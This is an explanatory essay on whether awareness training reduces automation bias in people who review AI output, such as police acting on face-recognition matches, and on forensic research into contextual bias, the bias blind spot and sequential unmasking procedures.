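# Whether awareness training makes human reviewers of AI output less biased

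## What does it mean for a reviewer of AI output to be biased?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It matters wherever an organisation relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, such as a radiologist reading scans that software has already marked or a police officer acting on a face match. Such a person is a reviewer, someone who checks an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it. To reduce the bias, an organisation can teach reviewers about it or change the procedure, for instance by having them judge the raw material before they see the AI's answer. Forensic scientists have faced the same choice, and many of them think that knowing about a bias does little to protect an expert from it.

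An arrest in Reno, Nevada, illustrates the problem. On 17 September 2023, face recognition software at the Peppermill casino identified Jason Killinger, a truck driver, as M.E., whom the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Guards handcuffed Killinger and called the police. The fullest account is Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), filed by Killinger's lawyer in his lawsuit, which quotes the officer's body camera footage at length. The officer had Killinger's driver's licence and a copy of M.E.'s. The faces were similar, but the names, addresses, signatures, heights, eye colours and licence classes all differed, and the men were five years and 50 pounds apart. A records check showed that both licences were valid. The officer told a supervisor that the software had found a 100 percent match, and explained away the second valid licence by saying, "I just have a feeling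 he's got a hookup with the DMV", the office that issues licences. Killinger went to jail as a John Doe, and his fingerprints then proved his identity.

In footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*, the officer considers the correct explanation, that Killinger could have a lookalike, but then reasons that the facial recognition software and the photographs point to one man with two identities. A federal judge has since given the officer immunity for the arrest, while other claims, including one of fabricating evidence, are proceeding. The judge also let Killinger add the city as a defendant, and the city's liability now depends on training, as Burt reported in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

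### The biases and the errors they lead to

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output from the system. In 2025, New York police made one when they arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, for an offence by a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall. A face recognition program had picked Williams's picture from an array of mug shots, and the victim then identified him (The New York Times, 2025). An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a small tumour that the software left unmarked. Omission errors are harder to guard against, because a reviewer who looks only at flagged items will not see the problems the system missed.

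Contextual bias occurs when information that should have no bearing on a judgment influences it. For example, two fingerprints may begin to look more alike to an examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes, as when a detective with a suspect in mind pulls camera footage only from that suspect's street. Confirmation bias can follow automation bias, as when the Reno officer, having believed the match, took a valid licence as a sign of an accomplice at the licence office.

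Another bias is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself. It can undermine any training meant to reduce bias, since a person can accept everything in the course and still think that only their colleagues need it.

Automation bias differs from contextual bias because the reviewer should usually give the AI's output some weight. A confession is irrelevant to whether two fingerprints match, so it should have no influence on the comparison. An AI's output is usually evidence, often good evidence, and a reviewer who ignored it might well make more mistakes. The reviewer is biased when they give it too much weight, and we need a standard to judge how much is too much.

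### What counts as training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments up to that time and concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This sweeping conclusion is hard to assess without knowing which training it refers to, because the word covers at least four different things. It may help to imagine the officer in Reno receiving each of them.

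The smallest form of training is a one-line warning, such as a notice next to the match result that the software makes mistakes. A briefing takes longer, with an instructor explaining what automation bias is and how it has misled other officers. Both are awareness training, which teaches people that a bias exists and how it works, without changing the procedure they follow. AI-literacy training teaches people what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to check them. An officer who had taken it would know that a match score measures how alike two pictures are, so a stranger with a similar face can score very high. In error-exposure training, trainees practice on real failures of the system they will use. The officer would work through a batch of matches from the casino's own software, some of them wrong, and learn afterwards which ones.

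There is no reason to expect general warnings, AI literacy training and exposure to AI errors to have the same effect. A general warning gives reviewers reason to be warier of every output, including the good ones. Literacy training and error exposure could in principle teach them which outputs to distrust, which is a more useful skill. So an experiment in which warnings fail is weak evidence against error exposure, and success with error exposure doesn't show that a general warning, such as a slide about bias in an annual compliance course, would work.

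A procedural safeguard is a rule or design that controls what a reviewer sees, in what order, or who decides. It does not depend on the reviewer's self-knowledge. In judge-first review, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's output. The officer would have written down whether the licence belonged to the man in handcuffs before hearing about the match. Forensic laboratories use a similar method called linear sequential unmasking (LSU), in which the examiner records an analysis of the trace evidence before seeing the reference material. A department could also require a second officer, who knows nothing of the match, to compare the two men and make the decision.

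A written policy is not automatically a safeguard in this sense. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of arresting a man for check fraud on a face match alone. According to the lawsuit, the police department's policy treats a match as an investigative lead that cannot establish identity on its own. Prosecutors dropped the charges after the man showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the detective did what the man alleges. If the account is right, the department had told its officers what to conclude from a match but had not changed how they came to see it and act on it, so in practice the policy was closer to a warning than to a procedure.

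### How to measure the bias

Wrongful arrests draw attention to automation bias, but they are a poor way to measure it. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen that followed from police reliance on face recognition. This count cannot show how often reviewers fail, because it leaves out officers who rejected a wrong match and made no arrest. A single arrest also does not show that the software caused the mistake. The Reno officer himself thought the faces were alike, and the guards vouched for the match, so he might have arrested Killinger on a guard's word even without the software.

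An experimenter can isolate the system's influence by comparing decisions that people make on the same cases with a wrong output, a right output and no output. Because people remember cases, a common design has each person judge a given case only once, while the group as a whole covers every case in all three conditions. The no-output condition shows how often people err unaided. Compared with that baseline, the additional errors people make with a wrong output are the harm of bad advice, and the errors they avoid with a right output are the benefit of good advice.

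A study needs a condition in which reviewers judge the cases without AI output, to distinguish errors caused by bias from errors caused by hard cases. It also needs to include correct outputs, because otherwise training that teaches reviewers to reject everything will appear to work. The share of outputs a reviewer accepts doesn't measure bias, because someone who accepts 95% of the outputs of a system that is right 95% of the time may be accepting exactly the correct ones.

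It also matters that the cases are the same, because AI systems may well fail on cases that people find difficult too. Suppose that reviewers err on 35% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and that the same reviewers working alone would err on 30% of those cases and 10% of cases overall. The AI's wrong answers then account for only five points of error, but a comparison with the overall rate would put the bias at 25 points.

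Reviewers are also harder to assess outside the laboratory, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Organisations can get round this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

Measuring the effect of training also requires a comparison with people who did not get it. Suppose reviewers follow 35% of wrong outputs in a first test, attend a briefing, and then follow 25% in a second test. Some of that drop could have other causes: the reviewers have had more practice, the second set of cases may be easier, and they have probably guessed what the experimenter is looking for. If untrained colleagues who took the same two tests went from 35% to 27%, the briefing accounts for only two of the ten points. The experimenter should assign the training at random, since people who volunteer for a course on AI errors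 may be more careful to begin with. Asking trainees whether they now feel more alert to bias is no substitute for this comparison because, given the blind spot, a sincere answer could have nothing to do with how they judge the next case.

### Why less bias can mean more mistakes

Even a well-run experiment can be misleading if the reported results cover only cases where the AI is wrong. The following example and its numbers are invented.

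A reviewer errs on 10% of cases when working alone. With the AI's output on the screen, the reviewer errs on 3% of the cases where the AI is right and on 35% of those where it is wrong. Assume for simplicity that the unaided rate is 10% on both sorts of case. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the reviewer's total error is

total error = *p* × (error when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (error when the AI is wrong).

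If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer errs in 3% of cases when it is right and 35% when it is wrong, the reviewer's overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 35% = 6.2%. The reviewer is heavily biased but still makes fewer errors with the AI than without it.

Now the organisation adds a warning that makes the reviewer more sceptical. The reviewer's error rate falls from 35% to 25% when the AI is wrong, but rises from 3% to 6% when the AI is right, because the reviewer now overrules some good answers. By the measure of the last section, the bias has fallen, since the harm from bad advice is down from 25 points to 15. But total error has risen to 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 25% = 7.9%.

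The result reverses when the AI's accuracy, *p*, falls below 10/13, or about 77%. At that accuracy, three extra errors per hundred right outputs cancel ten fewer errors per hundred wrong ones, so 3*p* = 10(1 − *p*).

| Accuracy of the AI | Total error without the warning | Total error with the warning | Total error working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 77% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10% |
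| 60% | 15.8% | 13.6% | 10% |

The last column shows that at 60% accuracy the warning helps, but the reviewer would do better still with the AI switched off. In this example, the same is true at every accuracy where the warning helps. This is because the warning cut the harm from bad advice to 15/25 of what it had been and the benefit of good advice to 4/7, which are nearly the same fraction. A reviewer who listens to the AI less, whether its advice is good or bad, moves back towards the unaided error rate, which is an improvement only if the AI was doing net damage. A better change would cut the 35% and leave the 3% alone. With rates of 3% and 25%, total error at 90% accuracy would be 5.2%, lower than any other figure in that row.

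All of this treats every mistake as equally bad, and often they are not. At 90% accuracy, the warning does more good than harm if a mistake on a case the AI got wrong is more than 2.7 times as bad as a mistake on one it got right. When the AI's typical error is to name an innocent man and the opposite mistake lets a trespasser go, a police department might well accept more mistakes overall in exchange for fewer false accusations, but it should know that it is making that trade.

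### When relying on the machine makes sense

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor automatic systems, objected to the way researchers talk about these failures. They use the word complacency for watching an automated system too little. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may lie in the design of the system. (Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a discussion of the term by an aviation consultancy, quotes the passage.)

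A missed failure does not show that a person was watching too little. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at a source that almost never fails, and will sometimes miss a failure even when dividing their attention in the best possible way. A check of AI output is worth making when the chance that the output is wrong, times the chance that the check would reveal it, times the loss the error would cause, exceeds the effort of checking. If a check takes two minutes and always works, and an uncaught error takes an hour to fix, checking is worthwhile once the system is wrong more than one time in thirty. With these figures, if a system errs once in two hundred outputs, a reviewer who approves them without checking is being sensible, even though the record will show that they approved every error.

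This objection is serious and partly testable. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model for calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. Comparing the model with data from earlier experiments showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit complacency as the cause. The model also showed that the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, which is less favourable to Moray. This result presumably depends on the penalties used in this simulation, but it means that a system's reliability does not always justify looking less.

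To tell bias from sensible reliance, one has to compare how much a person checks with how much the error rate and the stakes call for. A missed error is not enough to show bias. Experiments on simulated process control make this comparison by fixing in advance which checks a diagnosis requires and recording which ones people skip. Another test is whether people check more when the system starts to fail more often or when mistakes become more serious. Sensible reliance should weaken under those conditions, whereas a habit will continue unchanged. Such habits can form after very little experience. Aerossurance recounts a near miss on an English railway in 2015, in which a team walked back to work with trains still running because they had done the same before lunch and nothing had happened.

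Reviewers of present-day AI also cannot easily guess where the errors will be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the performance of leading systems "jagged", meaning that a system may do very well at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. A reviewer who checks only the cases that look difficult may be following a reasonable rule but still miss errors in the cases that look easy.

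Moray's defence applies to people who did not look. It is much weaker for someone who has already seen the contrary evidence, because they have already made the effort to look and only have to weigh what they saw. The officer in Reno was in that position, since he had the licence in his hand and the records check was complete. Going with the match could still have been reasonable if he had known that the software mistook one man for another less often than the licence office issued a valid licence in a false name. The reasons he gave his supervisor were that "their software is pretty cool" and that Killinger was acting suspiciously.

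## Does knowing about bias protect forensic experts from it?

A fingerprint examiner should be harder to mislead than a patrol officer with a facial recognition match. Comparing evidence is the examiner's whole job, it takes years to learn, and the suspect isn't in the room. Forensic laboratories are therefore a good place to look for evidence that knowledge and professional care can keep irrelevant information out of a judgment. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history, which is irrelevant to the comparison, more than 40% of the time.

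Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, ran several of the best-known experiments on contextual bias in forensic experts. He is also a leading advocate of the view that knowing about this bias does not protect them from it. He bases his argument on experiments in which case details changed experts' decisions, and on surveys and psychological studies that suggest experts cannot see this happening to themselves.

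### Do case details change experts' decisions?

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to the wrong man, and other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) used this mistake in an experiment with five fingerprint experts, each of whom had matched a pair of prints in earlier casework. The researchers showed each expert that same pair again, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. They told the experts to ignore this background and judge only the prints. Four of the five no longer called it a match.

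Nobody in the first study re-examined an old pair without the Madrid story, so we can't tell how many of the five experts would have changed their minds anyway. Dror and Charlton addressed this in a second study the same year, *Why Experts Make Errors*. Six experts, each with at least five years' experience, judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four that they had originally called matches and four that they had excluded. Half of the pairs now came with no story. The rest came with a misleading one, either that the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime or that the suspect had confessed. Laboratory heads handed out the prints as part of an assessment project, so the experts did not know what the researchers were studying.

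| Earlier decision | What the expert heard this time | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The suspect was in custody at the time | 4 of 12 |
| Match | Nothing | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | The suspect had confessed | 0 of 12 |
| Exclusion | Nothing | 1 of 12 |

This study is the source of a much-repeated figure. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, for example, reports that examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. That is four of the 24 comparisons that came with such a story. But the examiners also changed their judgments in two of the 24 comparisons that came without one, or 8%. If the stories made no difference and the six changes fell at random, four or more would fall among the comparisons with a story about one time in three. One examiner made three of the six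 changes.

The table also shows that all four changes followed an alibi. No expert changed an exclusion to a match after hearing of a confession, which is the mistake that could send an innocent person to prison. The study suggests that alibis may sway experts, and it shows that experts sometimes contradict themselves without prompting, but it is not good evidence that a confession makes experts see false matches.

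DNA, which many people regard as the most objective kind of forensic evidence, is harder to interpret when a sample mixes material from several people. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) studied a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and state law required evidence to corroborate such testimony. The analysts in the case concluded that one of the named men could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the plea deal. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive and only one agreed with the original analysts.

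The plea deal may explain the difference, but the original analysts also worked elsewhere, perhaps with other habits and rules, and the comparison involves a single case. Dror and Hampikian warn that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. Their firmer finding is that 17 analysts who shared a laboratory and a set of guidelines gave three different answers to one question. They also mention an exercise in which laboratories used identical data to calculate how rare a matching profile would be and got answers from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion. Irrelevant information can influence analysts' conclusions when the evidence leaves this much room for judgment.

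A better-controlled experiment comes from forensic psychology. Murrie and colleagues had around a hundred psychologists and psychiatrists score offenders' risk from the same case files, and randomly assigned them to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) recounts that those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. Random assignment rules out the differences between laboratories that complicate the DNA study.

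Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed the research in a 2019 paper, *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*. They found 29 studies across 14 disciplines, including 11 studies of fingerprints, but judged two of the 29 too flawed to be useful. The studies include one on whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected what sex anthropologists assigned to the bones, according to a summary by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. Among the studies of practitioners or trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in nine of the 11 that tested it. Knowing a previous examiner's decision did so in four out of four, as did the way examiners received comparison samples, such as one suspect's hair instead of hair from several people.

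These counts are good evidence that contextual bias exists among experts, and not only in fingerprint work. They do not show how large the bias is, because a study with a tiny effect counts as much as one with a big effect. Studies that find no effect may also be harder to publish. The effect probably depends on how difficult the case is. In the study of six fingerprint experts, five of the six changed decisions concerned pairs that independent experts had rated as difficult.

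### What experts believe about their own bias

Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017). About 70% agreed that bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole. About half said the same of their own discipline, and only about a quarter thought bias affected their own judgments. In 2018, Zapf and colleagues asked similar questions of 1,099 mental health professionals who do evaluations for courts. Nearly 80% saw bias as a concern in forensic evaluation, but just over half saw it as a concern in their own work, which was still a larger share than among the forensic examiners.

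About 70% of the examiners and nearly 90% of the evaluators also agreed that someone who consciously tries to set aside their expectations is less affected by them.

Fewer than half of the examiners had received any training about bias. Among the evaluators, those with training were more likely to call bias a cause for concern. Evaluators with more experience were less likely to call it a concern, both for the field and for themselves. The difference between trained and untrained evaluators may partly reflect who signs up for such courses. Nobody tested the evaluators' conclusions, so we can't tell from this difference whether those with training reach less biased ones.

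The gap between what experts say about their field and what they say about themselves does not by itself prove a bias blind spot, though many researchers read it that way. Suppose case details sway one examiner in four. Every examiner could then rightly call bias a concern for the profession, and three quarters could rightly say it did not affect their own work. Showing a blind spot requires evidence that experts have a poor way of checking themselves for bias.

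In 2016, Tess Neal and Stanley Brodsky interviewed 20 board-certified forensic psychologists and then surveyed 351 others, in a study that Palo Alto University's *What Works and What Doesn’t* summarises. The psychologists easily spotted bias in colleagues, but fewer had ever worried about their own, and some dismissed the possibility. When asked how they guarded against bias, all 20 interviewees emphasised introspection. The interviews produced 25 strategies, and the larger group rated all but one highly useful, with introspection among the favourites.

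Introspection is a poor test for bias because a biased judgment feels like any other. An examiner who has heard about a confession notices more similarities between the prints without feeling any wish to please the police. Emily Pronin, whose work gave the bias blind spot its name, and Matthew Kugler found that people judge others' bias by what those others do, but judge their own by looking inward for a biased motive. When they find none, they conclude that they are objective. A psychologist who always sides with whoever is paying may therefore feel fair even if colleagues see the bias.

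Telling people about a bias does not reliably make them recognise it in themselves. In an experiment that Pronin, Lin and Ross published in 2002, students rated themselves against their peers and then read that people tend to rate themselves too favourably. Most still said that their own ratings had been accurate or even too modest. Of the studies in this literature, this experiment comes closest to testing awareness training.

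In one exception, Pronin and Kugler's participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others after they learned that introspection is unreliable. Neal and Brodsky conclude that training should explain why introspection fails and direct evaluators to their own track record, such as how often they agree with the side that hired them. This seems sensible, but Pronin and Kugler measured what people said about their susceptibility to bias, not how they later judged cases.

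### Dror's six fallacies

Dror has listed six mistaken beliefs that stop experts from taking bias seriously. DiCiro and Sreenivasan apply them to mental health evaluations.

Two of the beliefs are that only unethical people are biased and that only incompetent people are. An expert who holds either belief will take a warning about bias as an insult. In a presentation to a National Academy of Sciences committee, Dror quoted a letter in which the head of the Fingerprint Society, a professional body, said that examiners susceptible to such effects were "immature" and should "seek employment in Disneyland". But an evaluator can use an accepted test, follow the manual and write a logical report, and still have gathered the facts selectively.

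Another belief is expert immunity, the idea that experience protects experts from bias. Dror thinks experience can make them more biased, because they work quickly by knowing what to look for and so may overlook what they don't expect. DiCiro and Sreenivasan describe a psychologist who has assessed thousands of people for faking mental illness. In this psychologist's experience, everyone who claims to both see and feel a hallucination is faking, so the psychologist is unlikely to correctly diagnose a patient who has such hallucinations because of alcohol.

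Technological protection is the belief that instruments, statistical tools or AI remove bias. A risk score may look neutral, but if its developers tested it mostly on white offenders, it may overestimate the risk that members of other groups pose. The six fallacies also include the bias blind spot and, last, the illusion of control, which is the belief that willpower can overcome bias. Many experts expressed that belief in the surveys.

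The illusion of control is most relevant to awareness training, which leaves people with little to do except try harder to be objective. Dror argues that trying harder is ineffective and can even backfire, much as trying not to think about something tends to bring it to mind. This is plausible, but the claim about backfiring comes from general psychology, and a fingerprint examiner trying to disregard a confession is doing something rather different from a volunteer trying to suppress a thought.

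### Has anyone tested the training?

Dror concludes that "awareness of the bias, per se, does not stop it". To test this directly, researchers could train a random half of a group of examiners and then measure whether misleading case details swayed them less than the untrained half.

There seems to be no published experiment testing whether knowing about bias protects forensic experts from it. Forensic researchers have mostly tried to show that the bias exists. An Innocence Project poster (2017), based on a survey of research across criminal justice, noted that few studies had tried a remedy and measured the result. In *A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment*, Neal, Lienert and colleagues carried out the first systematic review in forensic mental health to cover attempts to reduce bias as well as the biases themselves. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025) still found few studies that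 described effective remedies.

The claim that awareness fails to protect forensic experts therefore rests on inference. Case details sway experts, most experts do not think they are affected, and they check themselves by a method that does not work, so telling them about bias should not help much. The closest thing to a direct test is the Madrid study, in which the researchers told five experts to disregard the story, and four changed their decisions anyway. But the study had no comparison group without that instruction, so we cannot tell whether the instruction had no effect or a small one. It was also only a sentence, which is much less than a course.

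The inference also has a gap, because someone who cannot feel a bias can still act on the knowledge that they probably have it. An examiner who has learned about contextual bias might ask the detective to leave the confession out of the file, or write down an analysis before looking at the suspect's print, as in linear sequential unmasking. Surveys of what examiners believe about themselves would not show whether they do this. These steps are procedural safeguards, but the examiner would have chosen to use them after learning about the bias. The inference is much stronger for an examiner who already knows about the confession and can resist its influence only through willpower.

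Researchers who doubt that awareness is enough do not usually oppose training. Dror and Hampikian recommended training on bias together with procedures that limit what analysts see. Zapf and colleagues wanted courses to cover the bias blind spot and the weakness of conscious effort against bias. One good reason for training is that procedures work only if people follow them. DiCiro and Sreenivasan point out that evaluators who think they are unbiased may ignore effective methods because they assume those methods are for other people. Training could therefore be worthwhile even if it did not directly improve anyone's judgment.

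### How much of the research survives its critics?

*Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* (Curley, Munro and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough criticism of this research. Much of its criticism of the methods draws on Cooper and Meterko's own review. Many samples are too small, some researchers used statistical tests on data that did not meet the tests' assumptions, and no study explained how it randomised participants. Some participants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment and behaved accordingly.

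Curley and colleagues also doubt that the results apply to real laboratories, since most studies measure how well people judge images under artificial conditions, without their usual tools. The two fingerprint studies of 2006 were unusually realistic because experts judged their own old cases during what looked like normal work. But researchers can rarely get secret access to an expert's past cases, so these studies are also among the smallest. Dror and Charlton argued that comparing experts with themselves gives each data point more weight. This method does remove differences between people, but 24 comparisons are still a small sample.

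The bias researchers' better answer is that effects turned up across different disciplines and methods, which is why Cooper and Meterko considered the evidence robust despite knowing about the flaws. Unrelated flaws would be unlikely to keep skewing results in the same direction, although selective publication could produce some of that agreement. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) accepts that the bias is real but describes research on contextual bias in forensic judgments as "still in its infancy", which seems about right.

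Curley and colleagues also object that a biased decision can still be correct. They cite an experiment in which people comparing fingerprints declared more matches when the crime was serious, but were no less accurate overall. Other studies found that case details had no effect on experts who compared shoe prints or assessed whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. Irrelevant details might even help, because most suspects whose prints reach a laboratory may well be the source of the print from the crime scene. If so, a bias towards declaring a match would usually push examiners towards the right answer. Examiners also need some context, since one who knows nothing about a case may run the wrong test.

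William Thompson, who studies the use of forensic evidence in court, has answered the argument about accuracy. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, an overview of a collection that includes his paper, Thompson modelled what happens when irrelevant information lowers how much similarity an examiner requires to declare a match. In his model, even a small drop in that threshold can sharply increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

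Both sides can be right, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that 90% of the pairs an examiner sees come from the same finger. Without case details, the examiner recognises 95% of these true matches and wrongly declares a match for 1% of the other pairs. Incriminating details make the examiner readier to see a match, and the rates rise to 98% and 4%. Total error falls from 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%, so by this measure the examiner has become more accurate. But someone whose finger did not leave the print is now four times as likely to face a false match.

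The examiner's report has also become weaker evidence. A declared match used to be 95 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different ones. It is now about 25 times as likely, and the jury has no way of knowing this. If the detail was a confession, the jury will probably hear about it too and count it twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint report. So the court may get more answers wrong even though the examiner gets more right, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. Curley and colleagues accept the problem and cite the case of Josiah Sutton, whom a Texas court wrongly convicted of rape. The victim's identification influenced the reading of the DNA, and the DNA result may then have made the victim more confident in court.

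Dror holds that experts are just as susceptible to bias as novices, but Curley and colleagues cite a fingerprint study by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim in which case details influenced novices more than experts. The novices also made 46 errors, compared with the experts' four. Experts should make fewer errors with or without misleading details, so the error counts alone don't settle the dispute, but the difference in influence does count against Dror's claim. It doesn't undermine his weaker claim that experience makes no one immune. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) study bias, expertise and the evidence together in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*. This is sensible because a print that baffles a novice may be easy for an expert, and people rely on outside information most when the evidence is unclear.

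Even if experts turn out to be less swayed by case details than novices, this would not show that awareness protects them. Their greater skill at reading fingerprints is the more likely reason, and a course about bias does not teach that skill.

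## How does sequential unmasking work, and how well is it supported?

Sequential unmasking delays what a forensic examiner learns about the suspect and reveals it in stages, because an examiner who has not yet seen the suspect's fingerprint cannot interpret the crime-scene print to fit it.

### From DNA mixtures to fingerprints

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed the procedure for DNA work. A crime scene sample may mix several people's DNA, and some of it may be too faint for the test to detect. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may treat a doubtful signal as real because the suspect has that genetic variant, or assume the test missed a variant that the suspect has but the results don't show.

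Under the proposal, the analyst starts with the crime scene sample alone and records which variants it contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely the test is to have missed something. The analyst also records which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor. The analyst then looks at the profile of anyone whose DNA would be expected in the sample anyway, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the record. The laboratory next calculates how much of the population the evidence would include, and looks at the suspects' profiles only after that. Krane and colleagues point out that analysts already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when the police find the suspect by searching a database.

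The original version let analysts freely revise their reading of the evidence after seeing the suspect's profile, provided they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues thought this too loose, because documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but does not prevent it. They proposed linear sequential unmasking (LSU), which limits these changes.

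In linear sequential unmasking (LSU), a fingerprint examiner first studies the crime scene print alone, marks its features and records a level of confidence in each, for example green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. Then the examiner sees the suspect's print. The examiner can still revise the marks, because the second print may reveal a genuine oversight, but marks made with more confidence are harder to change. Revising a yellow mark is easy to justify, while revising a green one might require another examiner to review the print blind, or the laboratory could forbid it. Dror and colleagues also suggest simpler limits, such as capping the number of changes or letting examiners add features but not delete any.

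An examiner could get around the confidence rule by calling every feature uncertain. But when a print has many uncertain features, the suspect's print could easily sway the examiner. For such prints, the proposal suggests that several examiners assess the print independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's.

Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study as evidence that late changes matter. In that study, an examiner who made a mistaken identification had substantially revised their analysis after seeing the reference print. The significance of this single error depends on how often examiners make similar revisions before making correct identifications.

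### How LSU-E ranks information

LSU was designed for comparing a trace with a reference sample, but pathologists and crime scene investigators often have no such comparison to make. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka published LSU-Expanded (LSU-E), which applies to any forensic decision. It ranks each piece of information by three properties. Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its interpretation varies from person to person. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners should start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least biasing. For example, Dror says a detective should watch the camera footage before reading what the eyewitnesses said.

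LSU-E is also meant to make experts more consistent. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned LSU-E into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each property, explains the ratings and says how to limit any harm. Low scores are better, because higher scores mean the information is more subjective or less relevant. Their example is the Madrid bombing case, in which the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon, to the attack. The table applies their suggested ratings for each general type of information to that case.

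| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and document it first |
| Mayfield's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Examine it only after documenting the crime scene print |
| The ranked list of similar prints from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Have a colleague shuffle the list, and reveal the ranking after an initial decision |
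| Mayfield's presence on an FBI watch list | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |
| The first examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it from the examiner who checks the match |

An examiner checking the database list is a small example of an expert reviewing a computer's output. The ranking contains useful information, but it can also bias the examiner, who might look hardest at the top candidate. The worksheet therefore requires the examiner to make an initial decision before seeing the ranking, and to document and justify any change made after seeing it.

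Laboratories can also set a cut-off score above which examiners never see a piece of information. A cut-off for biasing power alone would not work, as Mayfield's print illustrates. The print scores 4, the same as the watch list, but examiners cannot make a comparison without it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues leave the choice of cut-offs to further work.

The ratings look more precise than the research behind them justifies. A verified alibi scores 4 for biasing power, but the only supporting study listed is the small one with six fingerprint experts. A colleague's opinion also scores 4 and has more studies behind it. But *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes an experiment in which 46 bloodstain analysts from five countries did not follow a colleague's reported opinion, although investigative information and other scientific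 evidence did influence them. A score of 4 is closer to an informed guess than a measurement, though the worksheet may still be useful for making examiners think about what they need to know.

### Does the order make a difference?

When the 2008 proposal appeared, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so laboratories that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had done any good. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune to such a general human tendency, and that scientists in most fields work blind when they must rely on subjective judgment. This is a good reason to try the procedure, but not a way to find out whether it works. Eighteen years later, there still seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned working examiners to LSU, LSU-E or their usual procedure and compared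 the accuracy of their conclusions.

LSU's first step assumes that seeing a reference print can change how examiners judge the trace. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim tested this in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* by asking working fingerprint examiners whether crime scene prints were good enough to compare. The examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw the print next to one that didn't match than when they saw it alone, even if the crime scene print was very poor. Analysing the trace first should prevent this, but the study doesn't show whether examiners then reach better final conclusions.

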